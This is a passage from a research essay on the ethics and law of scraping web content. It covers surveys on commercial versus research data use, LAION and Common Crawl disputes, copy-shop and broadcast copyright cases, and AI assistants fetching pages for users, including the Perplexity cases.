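| Health researchers | 69.0 | 57.7 | 58.7 |
| Tech companies | 68.1 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Advertisers | 67.0 | 56.7 | 55.9 |
| Law enforcement | 66.2 | 53.7 | 50.7 |

Participants rated use of the data by businesses as slightly less appropriate than use by academics, most clearly on Reddit. But the lowest ratings on every platform went to law enforcement, which makes no profit from the data. People were evidently thinking about what could happen to them. Commercial purposes did not receive unusually low ratings either. On dating apps and Reddit, participants rated personalised advertising about as appropriate as assessing users' mental health, and on Instagram they rated it somewhat more appropriate.

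Consent affected the ratings more than the collector's identity did. On Reddit, asking people first raised the appropriateness rating by 6.0 points compared with telling them afterwards, and never telling them lowered it by 5.0. The gap between asking and never telling was about 11 points, compared with about 3 between psychologists and advertisers. The differences were smaller on the other two platforms but followed the same order.

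An earlier survey by the same three researchers, conducted in 2019, gave 35 scenarios to each of 350 American Facebook users. Respondents rated scenarios involving tech companies 1.17 points less appropriate than those involving health researchers. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 9 times in 100 (p = .09), and researchers usually want fewer than 5. Respondents' concern about the two was almost identical (p = .96). They rated scenarios 2.6 points more appropriate when people were asked for consent than when they were told later.

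The lack of a clear difference does not prove that people are indifferent to commercial involvement, because the margin of error is compatible with anything from no penalty for tech companies to one of about 2.5 points. The scenarios also described the companies' staff as researchers, which may have made them sound less commercial. Each scenario combined several randomly chosen details, which produced some odd combinations, such as health researchers who wanted to personalise advertising. Three-quarters of the participants were women, and all of them used Facebook, so people who had left the site over privacy were excluded.

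Neither survey included a direct question about money. Both compared kinds of organisation, which is only one of the five senses of "commercial". A tech company may use data without selling it, and an academic may get a promotion from using it.

Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, asked people to make a decision instead of rating scenarios. In one of their two experiments, 1,250 American users of X considered selling a copy of their account data through an online marketplace. The buyers were university researchers for some participants and small and medium-sized private companies for others. People were 5.5 percentage points more willing to sell to the researchers, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = .088). The result is compatible with a real difference of 10 points and also with no difference.

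The experiment does not isolate the effect of profit, because participants also read that the researchers had ethics approval, and some may have preferred them for that reason. Participants were also deciding whether to sell their data, so they would have been paid whoever the buyer was. In the other experiment, where the buyers were all researchers, offering money made people 12 to 25 points more willing to hand over their data than asking them to donate it. No data changed hands in either experiment, and participants learned this at the end.

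Payment therefore had a larger effect than the type of buyer, although the two results come from different groups of people and concern different questions. This fits the idea that many people want a share of the benefit more than they want to keep businesses out. A person who scrapes X doesn't offer its users payment or let them choose whether their data is used.

### Attitudes to AI training

Opposition is much stronger when the question is about AI companies. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI, asking whether AI companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90 percent said no and 4 percent said yes. Among the practitioners, 64 percent said no and 31 percent said yes.

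Loakman and Lin suggest that the public may dislike private organisations profiting from the work of people they haven't paid, and speculate that owners would more readily give permission to models that are free to use. Their survey tested neither idea. The question mentioned only companies, so the answers don't show whether people would have accepted the same training by a university or a charity. The question also mentioned the lack of consent, which was the strongest influence in the surveys of social media users. And 83 percent of the public respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, so some may have opposed any training at all.

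Loakman and Lin's sample was not representative. They recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people answer one another's surveys. Most were European, and 30 percent of the public group worked in technology outside AI. A majority of 90 percent is large enough that a more representative sample would probably still show opposition, but the exact figure is unreliable.

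Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, asked instead who should own AI-generated art. They held a competition for AI-generated images in which 432 people took part as creators, judges or both. Participants were most likely to credit an image to the people who had made it with the model and the artists whose work had trained the model. They thought the same groups should have the right to display and copy the image. They were less inclined to credit the company that had built the model.

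On this view, cooks whose recipes trained a model would have a claim to what it produces, whether or not anyone sells it, though the claim is worth more when there is income to share. Lima and colleagues question business models that concentrate profits in companies at artists' expense. Their study supports paying the sources, which is only one version of the commercialisation view, and gives little support to people who object to any sale.

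### Why Nora might seem worse

At least three explanations could account for the feeling that Nora acts worse than Ines. Making money from other people's pages may be wrong in itself. People may take money as a sign of other things they have reason to dislike, such as scale and substitution. Or they may be prejudiced against profit.

The first explanation, that people object to making money itself, has the weakest support. In the philosophical theories, Nora's income matters at most secondarily, as a measure of what she owes or as an incentive for others to imitate her. In the surveys, businesses did only a little worse than academics and better than the police. Newman and Cain's participants minded Daniel's profit less in a business setting. In some communities a sale is plainly a breach, as among fan writers who share stories as gifts, but their objection depends on a shared understanding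 that most websites don't have with their readers.

The second explanation fits the studies of profit better, because people who read the word "for-profit" expected more harm. In ordinary life that expectation is often sensible. Advertising income pays for servers and publicity, so Nora's app can grow, while Ines may give up when her savings run low. Nora also earns more the longer users stay in her app, which gives her a reason not to send them to the original recipes. People who imagine the two apps a year from now may no longer believe that both harm the site equally.

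Whether a product makes money is sometimes a poor guide to the harm it does, though. Someone who judged by money would object to the subscription app (e) but not to Ines's free app, which does the site far more damage.

It is harder to tell whether people are prejudiced against profit or reasonably treating it as a sign of harm. They soften after a prompt about reputation and competition, which suggests that their first reaction was hasty. But the prompt covers only one side of the argument, and a reminder of what the recipe site loses might have moved them the other way. If people still objected after learning that the harm they suspected does not exist, that would be better evidence of prejudice.

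An experiment could test this with Nora and Ines. Different groups would read about one app each, and some participants would also learn how many visits the site loses, with the same number given for both apps. If people mind the profit because they expect greater harm, the gap in disapproval between the two apps should shrink or disappear among those given the number. If it remains, they may believe that making money this way is wrong, or they may be prejudiced against it. Showing other participants both apps and asking them to defend any difference in their judgments would help to separate these explanations. Another group could read that Nora pays the site half her income. If that made her app more acceptable than Ines's free app, which pays the site nothing, people would be objecting mainly to unpaid use.

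## Data collected for research and later used in products

Nora and Ines each copied the recipes and then built an app from them, but often one person copies the pages and somebody else makes the product. Suppose the maker of the free dataset (c) posts the 5,000 recipes for historians of bread, and two years later an AI company downloads the file and trains a model on it (f). She hasn't sold anything, and the company, which didn't do any scraping, can say that the recipes were already public.

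Someone who objects only to commercial use can still blame the company, since it sells the product. But they excuse the first copy because of the copier's purpose, and once the file is public, that purpose no longer limits how others use it. The recipe site's owner learns that there is something to object to only when a product appears, and by then thousands of people may have the file.

### The charge of data laundering

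The American writer and programmer Andy Baio was the first to set out this complaint in full, in "AI Data Laundering", a blog post of September 2022. He argued that companies routinely built on datasets and models that universities and non-profits had produced for research, and that this shielded the companies from accountability. In Baio's account, passing scraped work through a research institution has much the same effect as passing money through an honest-looking business to hide where it came from.

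Meta had just shown Make-A-Video, which turns a written description into a short clip. Meta had trained the system partly on WebVid-10M, a set of about 10.7 million clips that Oxford researchers had copied from the stock footage company Shutterstock. The researchers had relied on the UK's copyright exceptions for non-commercial research and private study, which would be unlikely to cover a Meta product. But Meta was only demonstrating the system, so the part of the charge about use in a product was still a prediction.

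Baio also described MegaFace, a collection of more than four million photographs that the University of Washington assembled from the photo site Flickr to test face recognition. The photographers had released them under Creative Commons licences, many of which forbid commercial use. Technology companies and security agencies obtained the collection anyway, and the university stopped distributing it in 2020.

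"Laundering" suggests a deliberate plan, but research data can also end up in products without one, when researchers publish it for other researchers and companies then use it. The effect on the photographers is similar, but whom they can fairly blame depends on whether there was a plan. Baio's best evidence of something closer to a plan was the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its maker, Stability AI, had helped pay for the dataset used to train it, which came from the German non-profit LAION.

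Dataset makers reply that open data keeps AI from belonging to a few large companies. Christoph Schuhmann, the schoolteacher who helped found LAION, feared that such concentration would have "really bad effects for society", according to Gulf News. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, argues that a right to read should include a right to mine, and that copyright should apply when an AI tool reproduces somebody's work for the public. These are good reasons to let companies use the data on the same terms as everyone else, but they don't show that companies should have it for free. Common Crawl says it supports fair compensation for creators.

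### LAION and Robert Kneschke

Volunteers built LAION's main dataset for roughly $10,000, according to *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, provided much of the computing power. His company later hired two of LAION's researchers, but LAION co-founder Christoph Schuhmann kept his teaching job. Google used LAION data to train its image generator Imagen.

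The dataset contains no images. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes how LAION made it:

1. LAION took the addresses and descriptions of images from an existing American dataset, which Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, identifies as Common Crawl's.
2. It downloaded each image.
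3. A program checked whether the description matched the image, and LAION discarded the pairs that did not match.
4. LAION published the addresses and descriptions of the remaining 5.85 billion images.

In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In early 2023, Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures. Its lawyers replied that it stored only links, so it had nothing to delete. They also demanded almost 900 euros from him for making an unjustified claim, and he sued LAION.

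According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION offered three defences: temporary copying, text and data mining, and the photographer's implied consent. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg accepted the text and data mining defence, holding that LAION had copied the photograph but could rely on the German version of the EU exception for research organisations. Kneschke had pointed to LAION's ties with Stability AI, but the court held that companies' use of the dataset did not make LAION's own purpose commercial. It also held that he had not shown that a company both controlled LAION and had preferential access to its results.

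Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It considered commercial use by others inherent in LAION's open-source approach, because results open to everyone are also open to companies. It also held that LAION could rely on the general mining exception, which businesses can use too. The agency's ban did not count as an opt-out, because it was written in ordinary prose and Kneschke had not shown that a program could have read it in 2021. Under the general exception, a company that made the same copy for the same analysis would also have won, so LAION's non-profit status protected it less than people who make the laundering charge assume.

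The rulings do not clear companies that later used the dataset. Because LAION published only links, anyone who trains on its dataset has to download the images again and needs a separate justification for those copies. A company doing so today might also have to obey the agency's ban, if current software can interpret it.

A Munich court went further in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, the music royalty society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the general mining exception covers copying works to assemble training material but not the training itself. Mondaq, a legal news service, adds that the court regarded lyrics memorised by a model as reproductions within the model. OpenAI has appealed. If higher courts agree with both Hamburg and Munich, a non-profit could be allowed to build a dataset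 that companies could not train on under this exception, which would answer the laundering charge quite well.

Kneschke appealed too, and the Federal Court of Justice heard his case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that downloading the photograph was copying. He also stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not its later use. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture at a time with its caption. LAION's lawyer called this a textbook example of mining.

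A few days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. If the German court refers the case, it can't rule on Kneschke's claim until the EU court answers.

### Common Crawl and the publishers

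Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2008 and gives away their text. It set out to give researchers and smaller businesses the kind of data that only companies like Google had, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. It therefore intended commercial use from the beginning, years before ChatGPT.

Academics have used Common Crawl's archive in tens of thousands of papers, on subjects from misinformation to public health. AI companies have also used it heavily. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, notes that the New York Times put the archive's share of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 at 60 percent.

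In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl's archive contained millions of articles from behind paywalls. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor, then run a small program in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. As PPC Land (2026) explains, Common Crawl's crawler never runs that program, so it saves the full text. *The Atlantic* also found that articles remained in the archive after publishers had asked for them to be removed, and accused Common Crawl of misleading the publishers.

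Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, denied the magazine's account the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He wrote that the crawler does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or evade restrictions, and that it obeys robots.txt. Both accounts may be accurate, because the crawler bypasses no access controls but collects text that the publisher plainly meant to sell. Publishers could avoid this by withholding the article until a reader has logged in, though some leave the text in the page so that search engines can find it.

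Skrenta explained that Common Crawl cannot remove articles from its published archive files without damaging the files. Instead, it leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools. But someone who knows which file to download may still get the article. A publisher that sees an empty search result could therefore easily think its articles were gone.

Two publishers' groups sent letters in 2026. In April the News/Media Alliance demanded that Common Crawl remove content on request and adopt new terms of use. Its statement, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, mixes a limit on AI use with a limit on commercial use. The group wants Common Crawl to prohibit use "for AI purposes", which would also stop a university from training a language model, while its president, Danielle Coffey, objects to commercial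 use without permission.

According to PPC Land, the letter also included a calculation that donors linked to AI companies or data brokers gave more than 60 percent of Common Crawl's donations in 2024. Skrenta had described such gifts as a small fraction of Common Crawl's operating needs and denied that donors had any control. The first figure is a share of donations and the second is a share of operating needs, and neither shows that AI companies chose what the crawler collected.

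In June, Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt reports that the group told Common Crawl to stop scraping its members' protected articles and to remove those it already had. The group called the copying unlawful "in and of itself" and said that Common Crawl had made matters worse by marketing the archive to businesses.

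Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. In his *Q2 2026 Update* that month, he pointed to Common Crawl's registry of websites that have opted out and its work on standards for stating such preferences. He had told *The Atlantic* in November that publishers shouldn't have put their content on the internet "if you didn't want it to be on the internet".

Researchers may lose access to web pages because of this dispute. Tobitt lists Common Crawl's crawler among the AI scrapers that news websites block most often, and a block keeps pages from linguists as well as from OpenAI. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) write in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that such defences have already reduced the information available online, and that owners are most likely to withhold the most valuable material.

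### Four remedies

Each of the main proposals for dealing with a change of purpose depends on somebody having the right information in time.

| Remedy | Who must know | What they must know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the collection by its foreseeable use | The collector | Who is likely to use the data, and for what | Before collecting it |
| Conditions that travel with the data | Everyone who receives it | What the conditions are, and whether they are genuine | Before each new use |
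| Payment when a product launches | The company and whoever distributes the money | Whose work went into the product | When the product starts to earn |
| Deletion | The source, then everyone with a copy | That the data includes the source's work, and where the copies are | Before anyone trains on it |

Foreseeability would count against LAION, which built its dataset for training image generators and had support from a future user of the data. It would count less against Common Crawl's early work, but Common Crawl frequently publishes new crawls and has made every recent one knowing that AI companies would download it.

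Almost any useful free dataset will attract businesses. If foreseeable commercial use made the collection wrong, researchers could hardly publish data for others to check. A narrower rule, like the one in EU law, could apply only when a company both controls the collector and gets preferential access to its results. That would cover a firm that set up a non-profit and received its data before everyone else, but not one that downloaded an independent dataset after its public release.

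Conditions put the duty on the later user instead. LAION advised against using its dataset for finished industrial products, but users can easily ignore advice. A binding term works better, though it is usually a contract with the person who downloads the file, and anyone who later gets a copy from that person may never have agreed to it. Conditions also get lost. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of them.

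Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* suggests requiring AI developers to disclose when they have used Common Crawl. This would not prevent any use, but publishers would learn which companies to approach. Common Crawl's current terms require AI developers to cover its costs if somebody sues, according to PPC Land, but this protects only the archive, not publishers such as recipe sites.

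A royalty owed when a product launches, as in India's proposal, suits a change of purpose better than the other remedies do, because the duty to pay begins with the commercial use and nobody has to predict the product in advance. But a company that trained on somebody else's dataset may not know whose work was in it, and a model given away for free earns no revenue to share. Payment also does not protect the privacy of the woman whose comment reveals her coeliac disease.

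Some publishers are trying to charge AI firms for scraping without waiting for a new law. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that they are adding website terms that permit scraping only for search, and will sue AI firms that do not pay their bills. A company that got the articles from Common Crawl could reply that it never visited the website or accepted its terms.

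Deletion is the remedy for people who don't want to be included, even for payment. It worked poorly for Kneschke and the newspapers, who could name the organisations they were dealing with but had no way to reach everyone who had already downloaded the data. Judge Alsup's ruling that Anthropic could not keep its pirated library shows that a court can treat stored copies separately from the models a company trained on them, so deleting the files may leave the models in place.

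### Why a trained model makes refusal difficult

A dataset's owner can find and erase the entry for a single photograph, but a model trained on the dataset has no such entry. During training, a program gives the model a picture with its caption, measures the model's error, and slightly adjusts the numbers that determine the model's output. Stable Diffusion has about a billion of these numbers. Each adjustment builds on the earlier ones, so the effect of one photograph is mixed with the effects of the rest.

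The surest way to remove that effect is to train the model again without the photograph. Mostaque put the computing cost of training the first Stable Diffusion at about $600,000. Retraining it every week to honour new refusals would have cost about $31 million a year, and many later models cost far more to train. A company can save money by collecting refusals and applying them to its next model, but people will keep using the old one until then.

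In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated images in its training data and got it to reproduce about a hundred almost exactly. A company can filter out such copies while the model runs on its own servers, but it loses that control when it lets people download the model, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion.

Deleting a dataset does not remove copies of models already trained on it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION's dataset contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Stability AI said that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion, but people already had an older version on their own computers. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of that version, "We can't take that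 back" (Fortune, 2023).

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum destroy face recognition software built with its users' pictures. That was practical because one company held both the pictures and the software. In the LAION case, by contrast, two non-profits supplied the addresses of the pictures, the makers of Stable Diffusion downloaded the pictures themselves, and the model was then released to the public.

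Photographers also had little chance to refuse in time. LAION downloaded Kneschke's picture in late 2021, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Have I Been Trained?, a website that lets artists search LAION's dataset for their own work, opened in September.

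## Fetching by a company's tool on behalf of one person

A user-triggered fetch is a page request that a company's software makes because one person asked for it at that moment. For example, a reader who pays $20 a month for an AI assistant might ask it to get the recipe site's rye loaf recipe and convert it to metric units. The company's software requests the page, writes her a short version and discards the page's code. She bakes the loaf and doesn't show anyone the recipe. A company that trains a model on the site, by contrast, copies its pages long before anyone uses the result.

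When a company's tool fetches content for a reader, the fetching is personal use for her and part of a paid service for the company. That doesn't settle whether her private purpose also excuses the company. American courts have dealt with versions of this question since the photocopier, and they have not always given the same answer.

### Copy shops

Michigan Document Services, a commercial copy shop, photocopied book extracts that University of Michigan professors had chosen for their courses, bound them into "coursepacks" and sold these to students. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Princeton Univ. Press v. Mich. Document Servs., Inc*, the shop did not ask the publishers for permission, and three of them sued. The extracts in dispute ran from 5 to 30 percent of a book.

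A three-judge panel first ruled for the shop, but in 1996 the full Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it by eight votes to five. Judge David Nelson, writing for the majority, left open whether the students or professors could lawfully have made the same copies themselves. The shop was a business copying for profit and could not rely on its customers' educational purpose. Publishers also sold permission for such extracts, and competing shops paid for it.

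The copy shop Michigan Document Services complained in its *Reply Brief* that the publishers could not prove the loss of a single book sale and cared only about money. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, it later asked the Supreme Court whether teachers and students lose their fair use rights when they ask someone else to do the copying. The Court declined to hear the case. Judge Gilbert Merritt had made a similar point in dissent, writing that lawyers have paralegals make their copies and that he saw no reason to discourage students from hiring help too.

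Two later cases went the other way. Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, released a mathematics curriculum under a Creative Commons licence that forbids uses aimed primarily at commercial gain. School districts paid FedEx Office to print it for their classrooms. Great Minds sued FedEx, arguing that the shop's profit made the copying commercial. In *Great Minds v. Fedex Office & Print Servs., Inc* (2018), Judge Susan Carney, writing for the Second Circuit, held that the schools could hire a business for help with their own non-commercial use because the licence did not clearly forbid it. FedEx had acted as the schools' "mere agent", according to Justia's summary of *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc* (2018).

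The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Great Minds v. Office Depot* (2019), although Office Depot had for a time paid Great Minds royalties on such copies. In both cases, as in Michigan, the schools chose the material, the shop's staff copied it and the shop profited.

The copy-shop cases differ because the schools had permission to copy and the Michigan students did not. *Copyshop Covered By "Non-Commercial" Creative Commons License* (2017), a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, notes that the trial court distinguished the earlier copy-shop rulings on this ground. According to BYU's *Great Minds v. FedEx*, the trial court reasoned that a person with a licence to make something need not do so "with his own hands". Creative Commons (2018) stresses that Great Minds never accused the schools of breaking the licence. A person with permission can therefore hire someone else to make the copies,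 but a business that relies on fair use has to justify its own copying.

The recipe site's terms allow personal, non-commercial use. By the reasoning in the Great Minds cases, the reader may use a paid assistant to exercise that permission unless the terms clearly exclude it, which the site could do by adding one sentence. The comparison is weaker in that the schools brought their material to FedEx, while the assistant fetches the recipe from the site and replaces a visit the reader might have made herself.

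### Recorders, antennas and television clips

Three cases about television involved machines instead of counter staff. Cablevision, a New York cable company, planned a video recorder that would store customers' programmes on the company's own computers. When a customer pressed a button to record a programme, the system would store a separate copy for that customer. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that the customer made the copy. It saw a significant difference between asking an employee, who then operates the copier, and giving a command to a system that carries it out automatically.

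Aereo took this design further. It filled warehouses with thousands of dime-sized antennas and assigned one to each subscriber who wanted to watch a broadcast. Its equipment then made a personal copy for that subscriber and streamed it to her a few seconds later. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, 6–3. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, thought the service was so similar to cable television, which Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976, that the technical differences didn't matter. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. The Court did not decide whether the same rule would apply if people paid mainly for something other than the transmission of copyrighted works, such as remote storage.

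TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the words spoken on them searchable. Its clients, mostly businesses and other organisations, paid about $500 a month and could watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News objected to the clips but not to the text search. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled that the clips were not fair use, because TVEyes was supplying Fox's programmes without paying for a licence. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote the opinion, though he had called a similar argument about lost licence fees circular in his *Texaco* dissent.

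| Case | Who chose the material | Who made the copy | Who profited | Result for the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Document Services | Professors | The shop's staff | The shop | Lost |
| FedEx Office and Office Depot | School districts | The shops' staff | The shops | Won both |
| Cablevision | The customer | The customer, according to the court | Cablevision | Won |
| Aereo | The subscriber | Aereo's equipment, on the subscriber's command | Aereo | Lost, over transmission |
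| TVEyes | TVEyes recorded everything, and clients picked clips | TVEyes | TVEyes | Lost, over the clips |

The results differ partly because the cases involved different legal claims. The Cablevision ruling was about who directly made a copy, and both sides had agreed to leave fair use out of it, while the Aereo ruling was about transmitting programmes to the public. The service made money in every case, so profit cannot explain the different results. The customer's choice doesn't explain them either, since professors chose the coursepacks and Aereo's subscribers chose their programmes.

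TVEyes recorded everything before anyone asked and served all its clients from the same recordings, whereas Cablevision's system stored a programme only when a customer ordered it and played that copy only to that customer. The assistant that fetches one rye loaf recipe and discards the page is closer to Cablevision, but a company that kept a copy of the whole recipe site in case somebody asked would be closer to TVEyes.

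What the reader asks for also matters. If she gives the assistant the page's address, she has chosen the recipe, just as a Cablevision customer chose a film. If she asks for "a good rye loaf" and the software opens ten sites to compare them, she has chosen only the subject. It is then less convincing to say that she is doing the fetching, especially from the nine sites the software never mentions to her.

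### Cloudflare's complaint about Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of visiting sites whose owners had refused it access, using programs that did not identify themselves. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and used robots.txt to disallow all bots. When it asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers contained details from their pages. In the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made 20 to 25 million requests a day under its own name and another 3 to 6 million without identifying itself.

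Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it. It also argued that its assistant is not a crawler, because it opens a page only to answer a user's question and doesn't store the page or train on it. If that is accurate, it is a fair reason to treat the assistant differently from a program that copies whole sites. It doesn't justify hiding who is making the request, which was Cloudflare's other complaint, because site owners need to recognise the assistant to decide whether to serve it, charge for it or block it.

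### What the companies' policies say

OpenAI uses separate programs to fetch pages for training, search and user requests. Site owners can refuse the first two through robots.txt. OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to the third, ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the action. The company previously listed all three as subject to robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Search Engine World still described the newer policy on 2 November 2026.

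Google gives the same reason and says more definitely that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". As of early 2026, Anthropic took the opposite position, telling site owners on its help page that they could use robots.txt to block Claude-User, the program that opens pages for people using Claude. If a recipe site used robots.txt to block all such programs, the reader could therefore be unable to open its page through Claude, while ChatGPT or a Google tool might still fetch it for her.

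OpenAI and Google treat the fetch as the user's act, while Anthropic treats it as a visit by Anthropic that the site may decline. The robots.txt standard partly supports OpenAI and Google, since it is written for crawlers, and a program that opens one page on request isn't following links across a site. But Google applies this view to very different tools. Read Aloud reads a page to someone who may be blind, NotebookLM collects pages that a user has picked as sources for a project, and Google-Agent moves around the web and carries out tasks. Google's policy doesn't distinguish Read Aloud, which gives users the page itself, from a tool that summarises the page and may leave them with no reason to see it.

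### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important ruling so far on whether the user or the company is accessing the site concerns Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which has an assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon for its user. In a letter of October 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome and demanded that AI agents act transparently in its store. Amazon sued in November under the federal anti-hacking law used in the hiQ case and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

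In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to shop on Amazon while the case continued, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how the assistant works:

1. The user tells it what she wants from Amazon.
2. It takes a picture of what her browser shows and sends this to Perplexity.
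3. Perplexity's computers analyse the picture and send back directions, such as which link to open.
4. Her own browser sends the request to Amazon.

The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation. The court held that this word means a person and that the assistant is only a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using such tools. In a blog post about the dispute, however, Perplexity had argued that AI was turning software from a tool into labour that a person can hire. That description would make Comet more like the copy shop's staff than Cablevision's recorder.

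The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and others had supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that civil liberties groups had also supported the company. Amazon asked for a rehearing and argued, according to MLex (2026), that site owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against what "potentially destructive" agents might do. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

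The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left Amazon free to set conditions for its users by contract. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could differ if a company's own computers contacted the website. Google says that Google-Agent serves agents running on its infrastructure, and OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that ChatGPT-User connects from. The reader's rye loaf request probably also comes from a company's computers, so the Ninth Circuit has not decided her case.

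This difference seems to carry little moral weight, because the recipe site would lose the same visit if the assistant sent its request from her laptop instead of a data centre. Breyer refused to let hidden technical details decide the Aereo case, but the Ninth Circuit had good reason to consider them because it was reading a criminal law narrowly.

Treating the fetch as the user's act also exposes users to legal risk. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers. He also recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers apparently ran themselves. A software company may become responsible if it does enough to help its users, but no court has settled how much is enough. If only the user is responsible,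 she could ask for a recipe and break site terms she has never seen.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the August ruling. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, which it says does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see users' passwords. Amazon now relies mainly on its conditions of use, so the next stage of the case may concern permission more than hacking.

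### Preferences that programs can read

The IETF working group behind Keller and Thomson's draft labels is trying to give site owners a clearer way to say what they want, and is also writing a second draft on how to attach such labels to pages. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a new line in robots.txt and a label that the server sends with the page. An earlier proposal, *Short Usage Strings for AI* (Thomson, 2025), states that such preferences concern only how content "is ultimately used" and not how anyone acquires it. A site could then object to what an assistant does with a recipe, no matter who counts as having fetched it.

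On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a separate, simpler draft to the group. It lets a site refuse AI training by several companies at once, using a section of robots.txt with an agreed name. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) notes that the three companies announced their support the same day but that none yet followed the signal. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it aims to do so "in the coming months".

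The new signal would rarely affect the rye loaf request, because answering a question from a page does not train a model on that page. Google may be an exception. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply the signal to grounding, where its Gemini model bases an answer on sources it looks up. Keller and Thomson's label for other uses by generative AI could cover a summary written for one person, if the group ever agrees on the label.

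### A million requests for recipes

Suppose the assistant answers a million questions in one month, each from one page of the recipe site, and keeps no copy of any page. At the earlier prices, serving the pages costs the site $10. The requests arrive at an average of about 23 a minute, which a small server can handle. If half the users would otherwise have visited the site, it loses 500,000 visits and $5,000 in advertising. If each subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 500 questions, the company earns four cents a question, or $40,000 from the million questions.

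If only the user who asked is responsible for each fetch, the site has a million separate complaints, worth an average of half a cent each, and nobody to take them to. Only the company can see the total and act on it, for instance by linking to the recipes or paying the site. That is a strong reason to hold the company responsible for the combined effect, even if no single request is wrong.

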